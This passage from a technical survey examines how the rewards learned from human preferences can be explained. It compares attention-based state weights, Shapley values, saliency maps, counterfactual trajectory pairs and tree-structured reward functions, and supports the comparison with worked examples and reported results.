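First, a transformer reads the states and actions in order. For each step t it produces a vector that depends on that step and the ones before it, but on nothing later. A final layer, the preference attention layer, turns this vector into a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a single number r̂ₜ, which serves as the reward for that step. The layer then takes the inner product of each query with every key. A function called softmax converts the results for one query into positive numbers that add up to 1, and these are the attention from step i to all the steps.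 The state weight of step t is the average attention it receives from the H steps of the segment:

wₜ = (1/H) Σᵢ softmax(qᵢ·k₁, …, qᵢ·k_H)ₜ.

The model predicts the preference from the weighted sum Σ wₜr̂ₜ, which takes the place of the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose a segment has three steps, and the attention from the first step is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), from the second (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and from the third (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Averaging the attention each step receives gives the weights 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If the rewards are 1, 3 and 4, the weighted sum is 0.2 + 2.1 + 0.4 = 2.7. The second step contributes most, although the third has the highest reward.

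These weights behave differently from those of Zhang and Kashima. Each weight depends on the whole segment, so the same state can have a large weight in one segment and a small one in another, and a later event can change the weight of an earlier step. The weights are always positive and add up to 1, so raising the weight of one step lowers the total weight of the others. The weights therefore cannot show that nothing in a segment mattered. A weight is meaningful mainly in comparison with the average, which is 0.01 in a segment of 100 steps.

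Kim and colleagues tested the model with their own preferences between pairs of three-second clips. In AntMaze, the hardest set of tasks, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. They collected 100 comparisons for each medium-maze dataset and 1,000 for each large-maze dataset. They then trained agents on the learned rewards and measured how well the agents did the actual task. In the maze and walking tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, while robot-arm scores are success rates in percent. The recurrent model in the comparison uses the history of the segment, as Preference Transformer does, but gives every step equal weight.

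| Tasks (average) | Task reward | Standard reward model | Recurrent model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Walking | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robot arm | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

Preference Transformer's average score on AntMaze is 49.35, more than twice the standard model's 20.16, but some of its individual results are weak. On one of the large-maze datasets it scored only 19.63, compared with 44.38 for the task reward. Preference Transformer differs from the recurrent model in both architecture and weighting, and either could explain the gap between their scores, so the table doesn't isolate the contribution of the weights.

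In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that preferred whichever segment had the higher sum of task rewards. In AntMaze, Preference Transformer still scored 50.00, against 26.31 for the standard model. Because the program counted every step equally, this advantage cannot have come from learning which steps the judge weighted more. Kim and colleagues think access to the history gives the model a better-shaped reward. On the walking tasks, the advantage nearly disappeared (80.10 against 79.60), and the recurrent model did best at 85.56.

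### Do the weights fall on critical events?

Kim and colleagues plotted the reward and the weight over time for two AntMaze segments to see what the weights respond to. In the successful segment, the reward rises as the robot approaches the goal, and the weight spikes when the robot turns right towards it. In the failed one, the robot struggles to get out of a corner and flips over. The reward stays low, and the weight spikes at the flip. The two curves differ, so the weight gives information that a plot of the reward would not show.

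The written instructions for the judges make these spikes more credible. Judges were instructed to mark down a robot that was falling or moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot, so their preferences did depend on whether a robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. Still, two plots and some videos are a small sample, and Kim and colleagues don't count how often the weight spikes when nothing of interest is happening.

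Gao and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that the attention weights are hard to interpret because the model learned them only from judgements of whole segments. For a task where a robot arm closes a box, they plotted the rewards learned by Preference Transformer alongside the true reward. The learned curve had more structure than the standard model's nearly flat curve, but it still differed substantially from the true one. Because the plot shows rewards, it is only indirect evidence about the weights.

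The state weights in Preference Transformer also don't show the rewards the agent receives, because Kim and colleagues train the agent on r̂ₜ, the reward before weighting. In the three-step example above, the second step contributes 2.1 to the predicted preference and the third only 0.4. An agent trained on the same model receives 3 for the second step and 4 for the third, so it has more reason to seek out the third state, the opposite of what someone would expect from the weights alone. The weights therefore explain the preference predictor, and an explanation of the agent's incentives must include the unweighted rewards. Zhang and Kashima's model avoids this problem because its agent receives the weighted values.

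In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) describe a more general version of this problem. Most methods train a model on preferences between segments, then train the policy on the model's estimates for single steps. They argue that this mismatch makes the signal for each step unreliable. Their method instead updates the policy with an advantage computed for a whole segment, which measures how much better the segment was than expected. They report better results than existing methods on simulated manipulation and walking. An explanation that lists rewards for single steps would therefore describe numbers that such an agent never learns from.

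### Weights from predicting the next state

In *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) take the weights from a separate model that isn't trained on preferences. They wanted a principled way to choose among the many reward functions that fit a small set of comparisons. They propose that people judging a clip attend to the moments that sum up what happened, and that these are the moments that help predict what came next.

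Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a transformer to predict the next state from the history of states and actions. Given a full segment, they look at how much attention this world model directs to each earlier step when it predicts the end, and average over its layers to get a weight αₜ. The reward model first computes its own rewards and adds them up. The method then divides this total among the steps in proportion to the attention:

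targetₜ = αₜ × (r̂₁ + … + r̂_T).

An extra term in the loss penalises the squared difference between each reward and its target. If the model predicts a reward of 1 for each of four steps and the attention weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the targets are 0.4, 0.8, 2.4 and 0.4. The total stays at 4, but most of it moves to the third step. Verma and Metcalf keep the plain sum of rewards and use the attention weights only to set these targets. The weights therefore shape the rewards that the agent receives, and the world model is unnecessary once training is over. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mistakenly describes the weights as multipliers inside the sum, which is how Preference Transformer uses them.

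The formula gives all the targets in a segment the same sign, a consequence the paper does not discuss. Attention is never negative, so if the total is positive, even a harmful step gets a positive target, and only the preferences can correct it.

Verma and Metcalf compared Hindsight PRIOR with PEBBLE, the preference-learning algorithm it extends, on six robot-arm tasks and three walking tasks, using a program to supply the preference labels. They measured performance relative to an agent trained on the true reward and averaged it over training, so faster learning also raises the score. Hindsight PRIOR scored 0.66 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.59 on the walking tasks, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for PEBBLE. On a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

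They also tested giving every step the same weight. Performance dropped to about the level of PEBBLE, so most of the gain came from dividing the return by attention rather than evenly. In another variant, they rescaled the attention and applied softmax, intending to enlarge the differences between steps, but their formula limits the largest weight to at most e (about 2.7) times the smallest. This variant worked about as well as the original. Quite different sets of weights therefore seem to work similarly well, so a well-performing agent is poor evidence that any particular set is right.

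There is little evidence about which states the world model selects. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of jumping between platforms, its attention fell on the point where the character leaps towards a rope. Verma and Metcalf expect the attention to find critical events in this broad sense, not to match what a person would reward. In an experiment that supports this distinction, they made the extra loss term so large that the preferences no longer had any influence, and the agent learned nothing useful. The main limitation they name is that different people may consider different states important. Because the weights don't depend on the preferences, two judges with opposite tastes who saw the same runs would get the same explanation of what mattered to them.

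An earlier version of the method did use the preferences. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) combined two sets of weights. One came from the attention of a next-state predictor, as in the later work. For the other, Verma and Metcalf trained a transformer to read both segments of a pair and predict which one the judge preferred, then computed the gradient of this prediction with respect to each state and action. This is the same calculation used to make a gradient map, applied to the steps of a run.

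The second set of weights accounts for the fact that a judge comparing two segments may prefer an uneventful one because something terrible happened in the other. A model that processes one segment at a time might credit the uneventful states, while a model that processes both together can attribute the preference to the terrible event. The method forced the gradients of the losing segment to be negative, so that its states pushed the reward down, and added a loss term that pulled the learned rewards towards the resulting pattern.

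Verma and Metcalf tested this in an 8-by-8 grid where the agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom right. To compute the weights, they described each state by simple facts, such as whether the agent is at the left edge. With 40 comparisons, the method learned a reward that was negative everywhere and became more negative further from the goal, as it should. PEBBLE needed 96. With segments of only three or five steps, both methods failed. The experiment used both sets of weights at once, so it doesn't show what the gradients added. The 2024 method keeps only the next-state attention.

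### Weights from an expert, and other work of 2025 and 2026

Gao and colleagues offer an explanation of why standard reward models fail to single out important steps. The Bradley-Terry loss only asks the preferred segment to have a higher total. Once it does, there is little pressure to decide which steps deserve the credit, so the rewards drift towards a common average. (Strictly, the loss never reaches 0, but it shrinks quickly as the gap between the totals grows.)

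Their remedy is to bring in a demonstration by an expert. For each step of a segment, the method finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance dₜ between the two. The weight is

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σ exp(−d/τ),

where the sum runs over all the steps of the segment and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ at 0.7, the value that worked best, distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 give weights of about 0.61, 0.35 and 0.04. The model then learns from the weighted sum of rewards, as Preference Transformer does, but the weights are fixed before training begins.

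On eight robot-arm tasks, with one demonstration and 200 labels from a program, the method usually did best. In the box-closing task, it succeeded in 41.2% of runs, compared with 2.0% for the standard model and 0.8% for Preference Transformer. With 200 labels from people, it succeeded in 56.4% of runs in that task, compared with 19.2% for Preference Transformer. Part of this advantage must come from the demonstration, which the other two models did not have. Gao and colleagues also tried using their weights to set targets, with Hindsight PRIOR's formula, instead of multiplying the rewards by them. This did worse in all three tasks they tried. In one that involves sweeping an object, success fell from 74.8% to 36.8%.

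These weights can fail as an explanation because they measure how closely a step resembles what an expert would do. An expert's robot does not flip over, so a flip would be far from anything in the demonstration and would receive a low weight, even if it was the only reason the judge rejected the segment. This is an inference from the formula, and Gao and colleagues do not test such a case.

*AttnSR* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, includes a control that would be useful for all of these methods. The method uses attention to spread the reward for an outcome over the steps that led to it. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, this raised the success rate by 5.84 percentage points over ordinary training. The control, which dropped attention and gave later steps more weight, gained 1.10 points. Attention therefore did more than favour later steps, but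 it may not account for the whole difference, because the control also lacked a component that adjusts for confidence. Kim and colleagues did not compare Preference Transformer with weights based on position alone. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) likewise moves a known reward to the events that explain it and keeps the total constant. In both *AttnSR* and *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, the outcome reward is given, so the weights explain how an outcome came about, not what a learned reward function values.

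Other recent work aims for accurate rewards at each step without using separate weights. *PRIMT* (2025) adds synthetic trajectories and an auxiliary causal loss to preference learning. Its learned rewards followed the true reward along a trajectory more closely than those of earlier methods, whose rewards were noisy even when they captured the preferences between whole trajectories.

Labels from several people create another difficulty. *PrefMoE* (2026) points out that most preference models, including recent successors of Preference Transformer, fit a single reward model to all the labels, although large datasets often mix judges with different criteria. Its model combines several expert networks to represent these judges. A single set of state weights fitted to such data could be a compromise that describes none of them.

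Researchers can also ask people why they prefer one clip to another. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare two clips and record the reasons for their choice, and the reward model learns to predict both the choice and the reasons. The reasons apply to the clip as a whole, so they do not identify which moments mattered, but they give the model some information about why a clip was preferred. Every method above has to infer this from the choice itself or from some other source.

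## How do state weights differ from saliency maps and Shapley values?

Anyone with a finished reward model can draw a saliency map of it, but the model has state weights only if its designers built them in. Zhang and Kashima, like Kim and colleagues, train the layers that produce the weights together with the rest of the model. Adding such layers later would mean training a new reward model, which might have different faults from the old one. Verma and Metcalf's attention weights are an exception because they come from a separate model of the environment. Anyone could compute them alongside an existing reward model, but they would describe the environment rather than the reward model.

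| Method | What it scores | What it needs | Cost of one explanation | Works on an existing reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | pixels or features of one input | derivatives | one pass forward and one back | yes |
| Blur map | regions of one image | outputs | one query per region | yes |
| Leave-one-out | any parts, including states | outputs and a rule for missing parts | one query per part | yes |
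| Shapley values | any parts, including states | outputs and a rule for missing parts | 2ⁿ queries for n parts, fewer with sampling | yes |
| State weights | moments in a segment | a special architecture | one pass forward | no |

Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most segments. Zhang and Kashima use 60-step segments, each with about 10¹⁸ subsets of steps. Estimating the values from 1,000 random orderings of the steps would take about 60,000 queries, which is feasible for a small network. However, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) warn in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that the error bounds on such estimates can be loose.

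Weights score moments and maps score pixels, so one can use weights to select frames and then use maps to examine them. In BeamRider, the weights picked out some frames in which only the screen flickered. A blur map of such a frame could show which part of the screen the model was responding to. Zhang and Kashima suggest using the selected states to build other kinds of explanation, but they don't draw any maps themselves.

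A map of their model would need some care. The reward is the weight w multiplied by θ · e, the inner product of the reward vector and the state's encoding, so a pixel can affect it through either factor:

gradient of R = w × gradient of (θ · e) + (θ · e) × gradient of w.

Mapping the weight and the value it multiplies separately would show which one the flicker affects. This procedure also depends on the selection being correct, because a state with a small weight never gets a map.

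### Shapley values when the return is a sum

Lloyd Shapley proposed his values in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. To explain a return, let the states of a segment be the players, and let v(S) be the return that the model predicts when only the states in S are present. The Shapley value of state i is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where P is the set of states that come before i in the order. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky explain, these values give out the whole payoff and satisfy three conditions. A player who never changes the payoff gets 0, two players with the same effect get the same value, and the values for two games added together are the sums of the values for each.

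Now suppose that the return is a plain sum of rewards, each depending only on its own state, and that an absent state counts as zero. Then v(P) is the sum of the rewards in P, and adding state i gives

v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) = R(i).

The difference is R(i) whatever P contains, so its average, the Shapley value of state i, is also R(i). Zhang and Kashima do not derive this, but it follows directly from the definition. For a standard reward model, even 10¹⁸ queries would only reproduce the rewards that the model already outputs. A learned weight that differs from the reward must measure something other than the state's share of the return.

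The result depends on counting an absent state as zero. Replacing each missing state with an average state of reward r̄ changes the Shapley value to R(i) − r̄. If the average were 0.9, a state with a reward of 1 would have a Shapley value of 0.1.

For a plain sum of rewards, leaving out one state at a time also gives state i the value R(i). This contradicts Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's claim that leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values except in degenerate cases. In their proof, they split the Shapley value into 1/n of the leave-one-out value plus a remainder, and conclude that the two values differ because the remainder isn't 0. But for a sum, the remainder is the other (n − 1)/n of R(i), so the two values are equal. They can differ only if the states interact.

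### A large weight on a state that adds nothing

The following invented example uses Zhang and Kashima's model with a reward vector θ of (1, 0).

| State | Weight | Encoding | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| B | 2 | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| C | 0.1 | (10, 0) | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |

B has the largest weight but adds nothing to the return, while C has the smallest weight and adds as much as A. The Shapley values of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 1. A weight only controls how much of a state's encoding enters the total, and depending on the reward vector, that part of the total may not affect the return.

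Attention weights in language models have a similar problem. Each attention layer adds up vectors multiplied by weights, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes little. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) studied this in the language model BERT in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives large weights to the marker that separates two paragraphs. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these weights tend to fall on short vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. They recommend measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

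This correction would still wrongly rank B first among the three states, because B's weighted encoding has a length of 2, while those of A and C have a length of 1. Length ignores direction, and only the product with θ shows that B's encoding points in a direction that earns no reward.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a model takes in hundreds of patches from a microscope slide but learns from a single diagnosis for the whole slide, much as a reward model learns from a single judgment of a segment. *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024) scores each patch by combining its attention with the prediction for that patch, because attention alone does not show how much the patch contributes to the diagnosis. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) describes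 an additive model that sums the patches' contributions to produce the diagnosis, so a patch's score can count for or against that diagnosis.

The difference can be large in practice. In one test in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), a network's attention weights scored 0.001 as an explanation, while methods that query the network with parts of the input scored about 0.04. For another network, which scores each item directly, those item scores reached 0.050, as good as any other method. This fits the derivation for sums, although the test did not involve rewards.

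The sparsity penalty pushes the weight of a state like B towards 0 during training, since lowering it would not change the return. But a single network computes all the weights, so it may still give B a large weight if B resembles a state that affects the return. The smoothness penalty can also raise B's weight if its neighbours have large ones. A state like C is more likely to remain after training, because the sparsity penalty favours small weights paired with long encodings.

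### Weights without a fixed scale

Multiplying every encoding in the example by 10 and dividing every weight by 10 leaves all the products the same, so the model predicts the same preferences and gives an agent the same rewards. But the weights become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01, and the sum of their absolute values falls from 3.1 to 0.31. The smoothness penalty, which squares the differences between neighbours, falls from 4.61 to 0.0461. Repeating this rescaling brings both penalties arbitrarily close to 0 without removing any state from the return. This ambiguity follows from Zhang and Kashima's formulas, but they do not discuss it.

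Scaling every state's weight by the same factor preserves the ranking, but a flexible network could also scale them by different factors. If A had a weight of 0.05 and an encoding of (20, 0), its reward would still be 1, but it would rank below C. The sign of a weight is also arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both the weight and the encoding leaves the reward unchanged.

Several things limit this scaling in practice. The weighting network takes the encoding as input, so its parameters have to adjust when the encodings get longer. Training starts from small parameters and ends after a limited number of steps, and the penalties begin small. Weight decay, a penalty on the network's parameters, would also tend to keep the encodings short. The paper by Zhang and Kashima mentions neither weight decay nor any limit on the length of the encodings or of θ, though it refers readers to a website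 for the training settings. These restraints make runaway scaling unlikely, but they don't give the size of a weight a fixed meaning.

The ambiguity weakens one piece of evidence for sparsity. Zhang and Kashima take the many weights between −0.1 and 0.1 as confirmation that the penalty selects states. Whether 0.1 is small depends on the other weights and on the lengths of the encodings. In the example, C has a weight of 0.1 but contributes half of the return. A plot of the rewards would show more directly whether a few states contribute most of the return.

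One remedy is to fix the length of θ and of every encoding at 1. The reward could then never exceed the weight in absolute value, so a state with a weight near 0 would contribute almost nothing. But a large weight would still not guarantee a large reward. The remedy would not change B's reward, because B's encoding and θ already have length 1.

In Preference Transformer, the weights in a segment add up to 1, so they cannot all shrink together. But different weights and rewards can still give the same contributions. In the three-step example, weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 multiplied rewards of 1, 3 and 4. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 with rewards of 0.4, 8.4 and 1.6 give exactly the same contributions, so we could not tell the two versions apart from a judge's verdict on this segment. The difference matters because Kim and colleagues train the agent on the unweighted rewards, which are highest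 at the third step in the first version and at the second step in the other.

### When the return is not a sum

Suppose an agent can pick up a key and reach a treasure chest, and the return is 1 if it does both and 0 otherwise. Removing either event reduces the return from 1 to 0, so the leave-one-out values are 1 and 1, which add up to twice the return. The Shapley value averages each event's contribution over the two orders in which the events can be added. The event added second contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each event's Shapley value is 0.5.

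Attention weights need not match saliency maps or Shapley values. In Preference Transformer, the reward at the treasure can depend on whether the agent picked up the key earlier. The model could give the key a reward of 0 and a weight of 0.9, and the treasure a reward of 10 and a weight of 0.1. It could also swap the weights and give the treasure a reward of about 1.11. Both versions predict a weighted return of 1, but the key is the more important event according to the first set of weights, and the treasure is according to the second.

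Zhang and Kashima's model can represent this task only if the state records whether the agent has the key. If it does, the model can put the whole reward on the state in which the agent reaches the treasure with the key. The return is then a plain sum, and the Shapley values are 0 for the key and 1 for the treasure, rather than 0.5 each, because deleting the earlier state no longer removes the key from the later one.

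The opposite problem arises when two events can replace each other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe two parts of a network that play the same critical role, only one of which is needed. Leaving out either one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both 0, while their Shapley values are equal and above 0. Similarly, if either of two keys opened the chest, leave-one-out would give both keys 0.

*Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) tests attention on sets in which the important items are known. It points out that when a task requires two kinds of item to occur together, or exactly one of them to occur, there is no standard definition of each item's importance. The key and the treasure are an example. An equal split is reasonable for dividing the return fairly, and leave-one-out is reasonable for finding which removals would prevent the outcome.

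### What it means to leave something out

Shapley values depend on how a missing part is handled, and this choice can reverse a ranking. In the three-step segment with its original rewards of 1, 3 and 4, the Shapley values equal the contributions 0.2, 2.1 and 0.4 if the weights stay fixed when a step is removed. But softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so deleting a step from the actual input would redistribute its weight to the others. If we assume for simplicity that every step distributes its attention in the same way and that the rewards do not change, deleting the second step changes the remaining weights to 0.67 and 0.33 and lowers the return from 2.7 to 2.0. Computing the return for every subset in this way gives Shapley values of about −0.22, 1.35 and 1.57. The third step now ranks first, and the first step has a negative value because it has a low reward and takes weight away from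 steps with higher rewards.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue more generally that attention weights cannot be Shapley values if one part receives more attention than another. Their proof uses total attention as the payoff and redistributes the attention of missing parts. Each part that directs attention then adds 1 to the payoff, so all such parts would need equal values. Without these assumptions the claim is too strong, because any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of a game in which each group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. The relevant payoff for explaining a reward model is the predicted return, and neither calculation in the example produces the weights.

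They also argued that *attention flow*, which treats attention as capacity in a network of pipes, does give Shapley values. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) disputes this, because the same flow problem can have several solutions, while Shapley values are unique.

Research on Shapley values in reinforcement learning mostly explains a single state, treating its features as the players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show that the result depends on which function is being explained. In one of their grids, moving north is best in all four states. The expected return after moving north is 8 in two states and 9 in the other two, depending on the vertical coordinate. An observer who knows neither coordinate would predict 8.5. In a state where the return is 8, learning the vertical coordinate lowers that prediction by 0.5, so the coordinate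 has a Shapley value of −0.5, even though the agent would move north and earn 8 without seeing it. The Shapley value here explains a prediction of performance, not the performance itself. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions for this reason.

A learned reward function is a predictor, so Shapley values can explain its output without this confusion. They would not show how a feature affects the agent trained on it. Calculating them also requires a way to fill in missing features. SHAP, a popular software package, draws missing values from other data as if the features were independent, which can create impossible inputs. Beechey and colleagues instead draw them from situations that match the known features.

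The unrealistic version can be more revealing for auditing a reward. In the car example, the dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Suppose the driver brakes in half the data, and a learned function returns 1 if the light is on and 0 otherwise, ignoring the brake. When both are on, filling in the features independently gives the light a Shapley value of 0.5 and the brake 0, which exposes the fault. Realistic filling gives each 0.25, because braking is enough to predict the light. This calculation is also correct, but it makes the fault hard to see. However, filling in the features independently requires querying the function about braking without a light, a situation absent from its training data.

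### The debate over attention as explanation

In 2019, language researchers began to dispute whether attention can explain a model at all. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks on tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. They compared the attention on each word with the gradient of the output and with the effect of deleting the word. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradients was about 0.37 when a recurrent network first processed the words in order, and about 0.65 when the network encoded each word separately. For sorting newsgroup posts, the gap was much wider, with correlations of about 0.1 and 0.65.

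Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that left the output unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Another set highlighted "was", and the network gave the same 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either is misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlations but reject this second argument. The alternative weights were chosen separately for each review, and no trained model had produced them. A model might also have several valid explanations. They propose first checking whether attention helps at all by fixing all the weights to be equal, because they see no point in explaining learned weights where equal ones do just as well. Equal weights lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy,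 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on hospital records of diabetes.

In another test, they gave the learned weights to a simpler network that read each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions, and 0.404 with equal weights. The learned weights therefore contained useful information about the words. In a similar task on anaemia, however, the weights from the model trained to attend differently did just as well as the learned weights (0.932 against 0.931).

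These results suggest more caution about Preference Transformer than about Zhang and Kashima's model, which encodes each state separately. In Preference Transformer, the vector for step 40 can carry information about a fall at step 30, so step 40 can get a large weight even if nothing happened there. Comparing Preference Transformer with a recurrent model doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, so it can't replace the equal-weights check that Wiegreffe and Pinter ask for, which Verma and Metcalf's attention mechanism passed.

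Attention can also be nearly the same when the outcome differs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies language models told not to use a certain word. In cases where the model was strongly inclined to use the word, its attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when it disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The paper describes attention as a signal of how the model routes information, not how it uses it.

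None of the experiments on learned rewards discussed so far directly compares state weights with saliency maps or Shapley values. Zhang and Kashima come closest with their removal test, which compares the weights with random choice and with each state's absolute reward. They do not mention Shapley values there, but if a model sums its rewards and absent states count as zero, a state's absolute reward equals its absolute Shapley value. Saliency maps score pixels, so comparing them with state weights would require combining the pixel scores into a single number for each frame.

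## Can counterfactuals or decision trees explain a reward instead?

Saliency maps, Shapley values and state weights all assign numbers to an existing run. Someone who learns that step 40 counted most still has to guess why, and cannot tell what the reward would have been if the agent had acted differently. Counterfactuals and decision trees are meant to fill these gaps. A counterfactual explanation shows an alternative run next to the original, with the reward of each. A decision tree expresses the reward function as rules that also cover states no run has visited.

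### Pairs of trajectories

Michaud and colleagues made their counterfactual inputs by hand. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert automated this step in 2024, in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*. Each of their explanations contains a stretch of the agent's run, an alternative stretch that starts in the same state but follows different actions, and the average reward per step of both. In their illustration, a car that drives straight ahead gets a reward of 4, while one that swerves towards the other lane gets 2. The function might penalise swerving or being near the other lane, and a reader cannot tell which from a single pair.

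Wehner and colleagues change whole stretches of a run because changing a single state could create a situation that no sequence of actions can reach, and would miss behaviour that takes several steps. Since a run has a vast number of possible alternatives, they score each pair of original and alternative stretches on six criteria.

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Validity | a large difference between the two average rewards, in either direction |
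| Proximity | similar positions, actions and surroundings in the two stretches |
| Diversity | a length, starting time and direction of change unlike those of earlier explanations |
| State importance | a starting state in which the agent's policy strongly favours some actions |
| Realisticness | a high average reward for the alternative, compared with the original |
| Sparsity | short stretches |

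The method rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Realisticness is meant to favour alternatives that an agent trained on the reward would be likely to produce. But whenever the alternative scores higher than the original, Realisticness and Validity measure the same gap, so the search tends to favour alternatives that score higher than the agent's own run. The paper also describes state importance as negative entropy, which is highest when the policy is decisive, but prints the formula for entropy, which is highest when the policy has no preference. This may be only a misprint.

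Wehner and colleagues find good pairs by adapting Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Starting from a state in the original run, the search builds an alternative one action at a time. It runs ten rounds before choosing each action. In each round, it picks a promising branch, adds an action, continues with random actions until the stretch ends, and scores the finished pair on the six criteria. The score updates the estimated value of the actions that led there. Stopping is one of the available actions, so the search also determines the length of the stretch. It ignores actions that the agent's policy would take with probability 0.003 or less. After trying every state of the run as a starting point, it keeps the best pair.

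A simpler generator, Deviate and Continue, makes the agent take three actions that lead away from the original run, then lets its policy continue until a random stopping point. A third generator, used as a baseline, takes random actions from a random starting point. Wehner and colleagues produced 1,000 explanations with each generator and drew new weights for the criteria every time.

| | Tree search | Deviate and Continue | Random |
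|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per explanation | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |

The weights averaged 0.5, so a pair perfect on all six criteria would score about 3. The differences between generators are statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each one, which is 0.37 to 0.49. The best generator's stretches also average less than three steps, too short to show much of the multi-step behaviour that was a reason for using trajectories.

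### A network as the reader

An explanation can have a high quality score without teaching readers anything. To test whether readers would learn from the explanations, Wehner and colleagues trained a neural network as a stand-in for the reader. The setting was a small grid representing a burning building, where an agent has 75 steps to rescue seven people (10 points each) and use a fire extinguisher (1 point per step). AIRL had learned a reward function from 1,000 expert runs.

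The network's input was not the grid itself but 46 hand-made features of each stretch, such as the number of people rescued and the average distance to the extinguisher. It learned from 800 explanations to predict the average reward of each stretch and the difference between the two. The test score is the correlation between its predictions and the learned reward on 600 unseen pairs from all three generators. Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive factor changes neither this correlation nor the best policy in runs of fixed length.

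The network learned most from the tree search's explanations, significantly less from Deviate and Continue, and far less from the random pairs. But no correlation exceeded 0.60, so the predictions account for at most 36% of the variation in the rewards. Wehner and colleagues suggest that there were too few examples, that the features lost information, or that the explanations covered too few situations. The learned reward was also noisy and often gave different values to situations that looked alike. Jenner and Gleave had found the same with AIRL in their grid. If the reward depends on something outside the 46 features, the network cannot learn that dependence from any explanation.

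The comparison shows that choosing pairs carefully helps, but all three generators supplied pairs, so it can't show whether pairing itself helps. Unrelated trajectories might work as well, because a network can learn from any trajectories that come with their rewards. A control with the same number of unrelated trajectories would test this. The comparison also used only one learned reward in one environment, and no human readers.

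People might well need different explanations than a network does. Wehner and colleagues tried 30 sets of weights and found that the network learned most when Validity had a high weight, while a high weight on Sparsity barely helped or even hurt. The most informative set still gave Sparsity a weight of 0.85, which they say may be a fluke. The network's results are a poor guide to how short an explanation for people should be, because a network can compare dozens of features at once and process long stretches, while people can follow only a few differences at a time.

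A pair adds information to a state attribution about actions the agent did not take. A learned reward function may give a high reward for something the agent has never tried, and scores for the steps of its actual runs cannot show this. But a pair gives only average rewards, so it doesn't show which steps the difference came from. If a three-step alternative averages 2 points less per step than the original, a single step may account for the whole 6-point difference.

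Later work on counterfactual trajectories has also addressed other questions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the smallest change in actions that raises the return. In one example, different insulin doses over an hour raise a patient's return from 12.8 to 13.7. Because the reward is already known, comparing the two trajectories shows how to get a higher return but doesn't explain a learned reward function.

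### Rewards built as trees

A decision tree gives the reader a general rule, which they would have to infer from a pair of trajectories. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learn a tree in which each branching point tests one quantity against a threshold, such as whether the goal is less than 1.16 units away. The leaves therefore divide the space of states and actions into boxes. A run's return is the sum, over all boxes, of the box's reward times the number of steps spent in it.

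The algorithm first uses the preferences to estimate a score for each whole trajectory. It divides this score equally among the trajectory's steps and sets the reward of each box to the average share of the steps inside it. It then repeatedly makes the split that most reduces the variation among the shares within a box. Once the tree reaches a maximum size, the algorithm prunes it to the size that minimizes prediction error plus a penalty for each leaf.

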